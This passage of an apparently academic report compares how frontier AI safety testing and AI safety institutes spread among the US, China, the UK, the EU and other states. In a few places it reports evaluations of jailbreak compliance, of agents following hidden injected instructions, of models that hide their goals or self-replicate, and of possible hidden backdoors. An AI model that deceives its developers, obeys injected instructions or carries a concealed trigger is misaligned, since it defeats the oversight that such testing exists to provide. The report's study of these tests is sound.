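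The states disagree about whether to require outside evaluations. New York's legislators first required them in the RAISE Act, then dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act does not, though the code does in many cases. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement.

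These texts are similar largely because their drafters worked from company practice. CSIS finds that stricter bills failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law. Anthropic also intended its proposal to inform the state debates. The reliance on company practice also helps explain why the rules spread so easily, since the largest companies were already doing most of what the rules required and had helped define compliance.

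### The US federal position

The Trump administration became interested in testing mainly because of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The order Donald Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary. Developers who take part may have to allow for up to 30 days of government access before launch, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models.

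The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate body in the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary tests in early August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House has not published the framework, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it withheld key documents despite settling a lawsuit over them in September. In October, the Federation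 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That label recalls the argument over China's filing system. Both governments now examine some models before the public can use them, and both leave outsiders to guess at the details. This resemblance is weak evidence that either government copied the other, because Mythos gave Washington its own reason to act, the American tests concern hacking while the Chinese ones concern speech, and American companies can in principle refuse.

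The U.S. Congress has enacted neither of two proposals on frontier AI. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the other, the Great American AI Act, which would combine a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year block on state laws about model development.

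### Two kinds of testing in China

China required safety tests before any of these Western laws existed, but for different risks. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require output to reflect "core socialist values". Companies test for this with question banks, which they include in their filings. The questions extend older Chinese controls on online content and have no counterpart in the Western frameworks.

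A second line of work, on catastrophic risks, began later and is mostly voluntary. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, which the CAC released. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a "toolbox" of risks and countermeasures, not a new law. The framework covers ordinary problems such as bias and data leaks, as well as the risks that people might misuse AI to make weapons and that future systems might escape human control.

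The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that version 2.0, released a year later, discusses catastrophic risks in more depth and focuses much more on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies release many of these, and a developer cannot recall one once it is public. Carnegie argues that China will need good evaluations if it wants to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation. The first two versions recommend testing, but neither sets a test result at which a developer must stop. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

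In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade group. The signers included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They agreed to set up safety teams, to have testers attack their models in search of weaknesses (known as red-teaming) and to be more open about their work. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, which Zhipu had also signed. But the Chinese commitments leave out the main Seoul promise, which was to define an intolerable risk and stop if they reached it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments.

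The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western company framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that develops models. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and released a report on tests of 18 models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use, while one that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a "red line", developers should halt development or deployment until they have reduced the risk.

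The researchers draw these lines by considering together where someone uses the model, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. For example, a model that can find software flaws is more dangerous if it has internet access and a criminal is directing it. The 18 models included DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models as well as American ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models did so for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

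Those results describe models from mid-2025. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a new version of its own risk monitor and reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What China borrowed

The strongest evidence of borrowing is *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), a paper that Shanghai AI Lab later used to guide its tests. The title refers to the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. The paper says the yellow line should "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's. It appeared seven months before the Shanghai framework, so the citation was not added afterwards to justify that framework. The 2025 test report also cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in its account of frontier risks.

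Shanghai AI Lab also used Inspect, free software that Britain's AI safety institute wrote for running evaluations, alongside a Chinese platform called OpenCompass. This shows that a Chinese state-backed laboratory was willing to build on a Western government's work and to name it openly. Using the same software does not guarantee comparable results, because testers still choose their own tasks and thresholds.

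The following table compares the texts.

| | Main risks | Where the line is | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks that each company identifies | Each company sets thresholds | No development or deployment if the company cannot reduce the risk |
| EU general-purpose code, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Each company defines acceptable risk | Developer reduces the risk before going ahead |
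| California, SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Each company sets thresholds; the law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developer follows its published framework or risks a fine |
| China's content standard | 31 types, from subversion to copyright | At least 90% of sampled answers must be clean | Filing stalls |
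| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Safety and security in general | None | Nothing specified |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion between AI agents | Yellow and red lines | Stronger controls at yellow, suspension at red |

Shanghai AI Lab's list of risks has much in common with the Western ones. It includes persuasion, which suits Chinese concerns about public opinion especially well but is not unique to China. OpenAI's first framework also included persuasion, though a later version dropped it, and the EU code covers manipulation, which the American state bills leave out.

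The term "AI R&D" changed meaning when it was borrowed. In American frameworks, it usually refers to the risk that a model could automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Shanghai AI Lab uses "uncontrolled AI R&D" for the risk that a model appears to share its developers' goals during training while secretly pursuing others. A model could pose either risk without the other, so an American and a Chinese official could both report a low risk from "AI R&D" while referring to different tests.

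A company can adopt the vocabulary of safety testing by writing a document with the right headings, but to adopt the practice it must run difficult tests, let others see the results and accept delay when they are bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks for some of the details that distinguish the practice from the vocabulary, such as how much time, access and expertise outside testers get. Shanghai AI Lab comes closer to the practice than the industry commitments do, because it published its methods and results. But it mostly tested other organisations' models. If DeepSeek's next model crossed a red line in the lab's tests, the lab could publish the result but could not make DeepSeek stop.

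The newest counts of what Chinese developers disclose are from about 2025. METR lists 12 developers with published frontier safety policies, including South Korea's Naver, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Canada's Cohere, but no Chinese developers. AI Frontiers reports that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. By these counts, no Chinese company had published a full framework, though one state-backed laboratory had published both a framework and test results. Companies may test their models privately. Practice may also be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

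### Testing a rival's models

The United States also tests Chinese models and publishes the results. Trump told CAISI to do this in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, and CAISI published its first report that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

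When CAISI's testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hidden instructions to abandon the user's task and do something harmful. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Chinese regulators test for political content too, but with the opposite standard for what counts as a wrong answer.

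In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 used a statistical model from educational testing. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

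p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ_i is the ability of the model and δ_j is the difficulty of the task. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier.

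DeepSeek's own figures had implied a lag of about two months. The gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even by accident, which is a good reason to use private ones, but outsiders cannot check private tests.

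*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay by Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, makes this objection to the first report. It also criticizes CAISI for not testing American models for American bias, and for not distinguishing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, from the downloaded weights, which can run without sending data anywhere. The point about bias is fair, because testing only for the rival's propaganda cannot show whose models are more neutral.

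Another of Hartford's objections, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, is weaker because the American group included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released with open weights. The later reports also address part of the complaint about secrecy. CAISI chose its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and one of them, ARC-AGI-2, came from an outside foundation. DeepSeek trailed on that test too, scoring 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American competitor on five of seven tests.

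The political presentation is harder to defend. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the first report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI itself was much more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its warning that the measurements had "methodological limitations" and did not establish any model's general superiority. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

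In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested the hacking skills of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

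A Western company with such a result could delay its model or add filters. The US and British governments could not do either to Kimi K3, but they could warn potential users, prepare defences or restrict the model at home. In this setting, an evaluation does less to slow development than to inform users and governments about a model's risks.

After The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that the White House was reining in CAISI, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked officials to let it keep publishing, arguing in part that its work helped Americans avoid unsafe Chinese systems. CAISI later published assessments of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so any order to stop publishing either did not cover Chinese models or did not last. The order of June 2026, meanwhile, classified the new process for testing American models' hacking skills.

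Good test results would not necessarily clear a Chinese model of suspicion either. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models could differ from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is technically possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But such suspicion leaves Chinese companies with little to gain in Washington from scoring well.

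Chinese commentators have noticed the political use of these assessments. In September 2026 the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urging the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. In its introduction, the journal said that such threats ultimately served to lobby for the suppression of China. Chinese companies have a reason to keep alarming test results private, even if their engineers admire the Western frameworks, because publishing them would give American politicians more material for bans.

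## Why did so many governments set up AI safety institutes, and why is China's different?

The two state bodies that jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 started as AI safety institutes in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts ten jurisdictions that had launched such an institute by February 2025, when China presented its own equivalent at a summit in Paris.

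### The British original

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Sunak said on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, and the government launched the institute a week later at the Bletchley Park summit. Its jobs were to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and exchange information with other governments, companies and researchers.

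The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Politico reported in April 2024 that, despite the testing agreement reached at Bletchley, the institute had been unable to test most new models before release. Two months later it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the public could use it.

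The institute's money and expertise partly made up for its lack of legal power. It has a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, according to Singer and colleagues. Some of its senior people came from the companies whose models it tests, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. A company benefits from giving such testers early access because they may find a problem that its own staff missed.

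### How the idea spread

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, announced an American institute in London on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech. The two governments were working closely, so the Americans probably took the name and format from Britain. But much of the institute's work came from Joe Biden's order of 30 October, which had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing models. The new institute became part of NIST.

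Japan opened an institute inside a government information technology agency in February 2024. In May, Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had existed since 2022, as its institute. Canada and South Korea launched theirs that November. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and both divided the work among existing organisations.

The EU's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024, takes part in the same meetings but has much more power than the British institute, which can only ask developers to cooperate. The Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and, since August 2026, impose fines.

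The United States and Japan already had their own institutes when the British one published its first test results in May 2024. These early copies can't have been based on its results, so emulation explains them better. Diplomacy soon added a practical reason to set up an institute. At the Seoul summit that same month, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of institutes, and a government that wanted to take part needed somebody to send. An institute wasn't strictly necessary, though, since Kenya joined the network without one and Australia announced its own only in November 2025, a year after the first meeting.

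An institute was also easy to set up. It put no duties on companies and usually needed no new law, so governments avoided the kind of fight that registers and compulsory outside evaluations caused. In Weyland's terms, the principle that a government should be able to examine advanced AI for itself spread, but the resulting organisations are very different.

| | Launched | Form | Main functions | Budget | Can it regulate? |
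|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Part of a ministry | Tests models, does research, shares information | £50 million a year at first | No |
| US | November 2023 | Part of NIST | Tests models by agreement, writes guidance, assesses foreign models | $10 million a year | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a government IT agency | Writes testing guides, coordinates ministries | Within the agency's budget | No |
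| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Part of the Commission | Enforces rules on general-purpose models | Within the Commission's budget | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | University research centre | Research on testing, joint tests | S$50 million for the host centre | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government office working through research bodies | Funds and coordinates research | C$50 million over five years | No |
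| France | January 2025 | Network of existing bodies | Coordinates research and evaluation | No budget line of its own | No |
| China | February 2025 | Network of eight existing bodies | Represents China abroad | None of its own | No |

The United States has the most advanced AI companies but one of the smaller AI safety institute budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts American spending at about one-eighth of Britain's, which implies that the British budget has grown to roughly $80 million.

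The institutes' focus changed as well as their form. Singer and colleagues find that the early focus on catastrophic risks weakened as more governments joined. When France and India announced their institutes, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, but China returned to that concern.

### How China came to have a counterpart

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. According to Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, the creation of the British and American institutes gave a small group of these scientists a concrete aim, which was to have a Chinese body that could deal with the foreign ones.

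In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision. It did not say which risks it meant, and an official commentary mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. Observers nevertheless took the decision as a sign that a national institute might follow.

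More would-be institutes then opened, one in Shanghai in July and another in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In a speech at the United Nations that September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement. The international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not a member.

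The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two think tanks linked to the industry ministry.

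The experts behind the association had standing in China and abroad. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would "be eliminated" by AI if they did nothing about it. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's main public advocate. Yao and Xue had already signed joint warnings with Western scientists.

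Their concern does not explain why the state agreed. Fu wrote that the association had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official of China's powerful planning commission publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues think the leadership mainly wanted a place in international discussions. Its priority at home was economic growth, and a body representing China abroad would put no new burden on DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the leadership also showed some concern about the risks. The official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response.

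Several influential organisations wanted to be China's institute. With a network, the government avoided choosing between them and postponed deciding which ministry should control the testing of frontier models. The new Beijing and Shanghai institutes are not listed as members, although Zeng, who runs the Beijing one, is connected to CnAISDA through the Academy of Sciences. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, one of the two think tanks, which had done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it provides administrative support or represents industry.

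### What it has done since

CnAISDA's founding document, which it presented in Paris, makes six proposals. They include keeping the UN at the centre of AI governance and giving safety institutes an active part in discussing risks and sharing good practice. The English text calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls only for early warning about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. This could be a translator's choice, but the Chinese companies had also left thresholds out of their own safety commitments two months earlier.

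In her article announcing the association, Fu defended China's open models. She accepted that criminals might misuse them more easily, but argued that openness also helps people find faults. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the international report on AI safety, had warned about the risks of releasing powerful models openly.

The association was busiest at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The industry's safety commitments also reappeared there under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more about frontier risks. This was the second round that DeepSeek did not join, although a reader commented below the AI Frontiers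 article that it was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign.

A year later, CnAISDA held a closed evening discussion at the same conference for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on automated evaluation of frontier models, and that participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. It also says that CnAISDA will "continue to advance research" on evaluation, which is more than CnAISDA first promised.

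The association still does not do the research itself. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its official address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, confirms that the association does not test models, although several members do. Most of what outsiders know about the association's origins comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article, so the two accounts are not independent.

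### A copy, an adaptation or a diplomatic counterpart?

The evidence that China borrowed the idea of an institute is stronger than the evidence for labels or registers. CnAISDA's founding document mentions the institutes that other countries had set up and proposes to "seize this opportunity". The official list of side events in Paris called the association the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its website is only in English, which has no obvious domestic purpose. Without the foreign institutes, Chinese laboratories would probably still test models, as some did before, but nobody would have needed this association.

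CnAISDA lacks the main function of the British original, so it is clearly not a copy. It may be closer to the networks in Canada, France and India, whose approach Singer and colleagues say China follows. But direct borrowing is unlikely, because Zeng's slide in September 2024 already named a "network", two months before Canada launched its institute and four months before the French and Indian announcements. Competition among Chinese institutions is enough to explain the structure.

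China's version is better described as an adaptation. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order. The Chinese order suits a domestic audience, since Chinese policy gives equal weight to development and security, and the English order suits the foreign institutes, which were set up to deal with safety. The Chinese name also includes the word for "network", which the official English version replaces with "association", perhaps to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes.

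But in practice CnAISDA has so far been mainly a diplomatic counterpart. It organises meetings and speaks for China, and there is no public sign that it has changed how any Chinese company tests a model. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this an incomplete transfer, because China adopted the institute without the testing. The Chinese government may not see that as a failure if its aim was representation. Yao and his colleagues wanted more, and both motives can exist in the same organisation. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's influence to come mostly from raising the standing of experts who care about catastrophic risks. That influence would be slow to appear and hard to measure.

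### The network China did not join

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute was its first chair.

For the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, how often it invented facts, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores, even on standard public tests. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two models in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for problems such as leaking private data and helping with fraud. These were modest subjects for governments worried about catastrophe, but institutes need to get consistent results on simple tests before they can usefully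 compare results on biological weapons.

It is unclear who decided that China should stay out. DigiChina reports several theories that observers shared privately: China was too slow to create an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and not being invited. Individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco meetings.

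Before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, set out the arguments for and against including China. One argument for inclusion is that China develops models close to the frontier, and an AI-enabled cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach any country. Common testing standards would also be less useful if they didn't cover such a large developer. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments had also promised to support an "internationally inclusive" scientific network.

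The main argument against admitting China is that a rival could use what institutes know to build stronger systems. Testers see details of unreleased models and develop techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Results on hacking or weapons may be too sensitive to share even with allies, and companies might stop cooperating if they thought their secrets could reach Beijing. American export controls are another obstacle. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to it. The listing also discourages conversations with the academy, although it does not forbid them.

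Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which China, or particular Chinese universities and scientists, would be non-voting associates or observers and could join working groups on harmless subjects. Adan and colleagues considered it low-risk to share things such as testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute.

The network has since moved towards that kind of subject. In December 2025, members agreed in San Diego to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. In July 2026 the network issued *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance on automated tests of language models, which UK AISI (2026) posted on its website.

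Secrecy is a poor reason to keep Chinese scientists out of work that ends in a public document, because they can read the guidance anyway and exclusion only prevents them from influencing it. But members have other reasons to exclude them. NIST (2026) says that the American centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts. A government that sees itself as competing over standards will not be eager to let its main competitor help write them.

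China has meanwhile built its own forum. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in Shanghai in July 2026. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. It is a broad organisation for AI governance and development, so it could exist alongside the network of institutes. But it gives Beijing less reason to ask to join a network that other governments built.

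Other countries have had limited contact with China outside the network. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. Asia Society finds that American officials, including those from the American centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts.

### What the new names changed

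The British institute, the American one and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute changed first, three days after CnAISDA's launch, when technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The change would be hard to express in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security.

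The institute kept most of its original work after the name change. It continued to test frontier models before release, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, a central concern at the Bletchley summit.

The American institute has had three names. Its founding director left soon after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticised earlier AI policy as censorship and regulation in disguise. Singer and colleagues found that CAISI kept many of the institute's functions. Besides testing Chinese models, it gained another political job, resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies.

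The centre's leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Asia Society attributes his removal to his previous job at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

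By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows a White House campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, reports that the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights.

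Other changes that autumn mattered more than the name. ABC News reports that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please technology companies. The earlier tests of Chinese models raised a similar worry about politics, but outsiders could read the results.

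Britain renamed its institute but kept most of the original idea. The American institute survived and signed up more companies, but lost much of its independence and openness. China's CnAISDA still has "safety" in its English name and catastrophic risk in its founding document, but it has never had the capacity to test a model. Counting the countries that have an AI safety institute would hide these differences.

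Members of the US Congress have tried to make the American centre harder to abolish. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write it into law, renaming it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. If the bill became law, the White House could not abolish the centre, though it could still choose who runs it.

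These differences now make diplomacy harder. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, with talks due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Asia Society argues that each government separates the people who understand frontier models from those who can make decisions, and that an American agency and a Chinese network are awkward partners. It suggests that talks might push China to concentrate testing in a few stronger CnAISDA members. Some people quoted by ABC News think closer ties to the White House could bring the American centre more money and influence. If so, those ties might make it a more useful negotiating partner, even though they threaten its independence.

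## Who carries ideas between rival governments?

Officials in Washington and Beijing seldom discuss AI safety with each other, so each government learns about the other's ideas mostly through intermediaries. Scientists meet at private conferences, analysts translate foreign rules, companies work under several legal systems, and committees write international standards and reports.

### When officials listen to experts

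Much of the research on epistemic communities, such as the economists who helped to spread privatisation, starts from Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. In Haas's definition, the members have recognised expertise that bears on policy, and they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would help;
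- standards for judging evidence in their field;
- a common policy project.

The shared beliefs about causes help distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined those beliefs, Haas would expect the experts to withdraw from the debate and an interest group to carry on. In negotiations over whaling, for example, the whale biologists were an epistemic community, but the whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners were not.

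Officials turn to such experts when they are uncertain, especially if their success depends on what other governments do or if they can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. They often ask for help only in a crisis. Leaders may not know then which policy would serve their own interests, so experts can influence a government's goals as well as how it pursues them. Experts who then get posts in ministries or international organisations can keep that influence after the crisis.

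Haas also says that officials may consult experts to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Politics also limits what expert agreement can achieve. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War, and found that they could reach agreement only on subjects removed from the main political fights.

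AI safety fits Haas's conditions for uncertainty well. No government can protect itself from a rival's dangerous model just by regulating its own companies, and nobody can estimate the risk with much confidence. The scientists who warn of catastrophe fit the definition of an epistemic community less well. They share values and a policy project, but other AI researchers doubt that humans are likely to lose control of AI, and the field has no agreed test to settle the question.

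### Tracing a Chinese rule to its sources

To show that experts influenced a rule, a researcher has to trace their idea into its text. Sheehan (2024) did this for the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. He broke each finished regulation into its terms and requirements and looked for where each of these had first appeared. He also spoke to people who had advised the drafters.

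In Sheehan's model, Chinese AI rules pass through a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a problem, and the views of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate solutions, and the bureaucracy writes the text. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally directed these rules.

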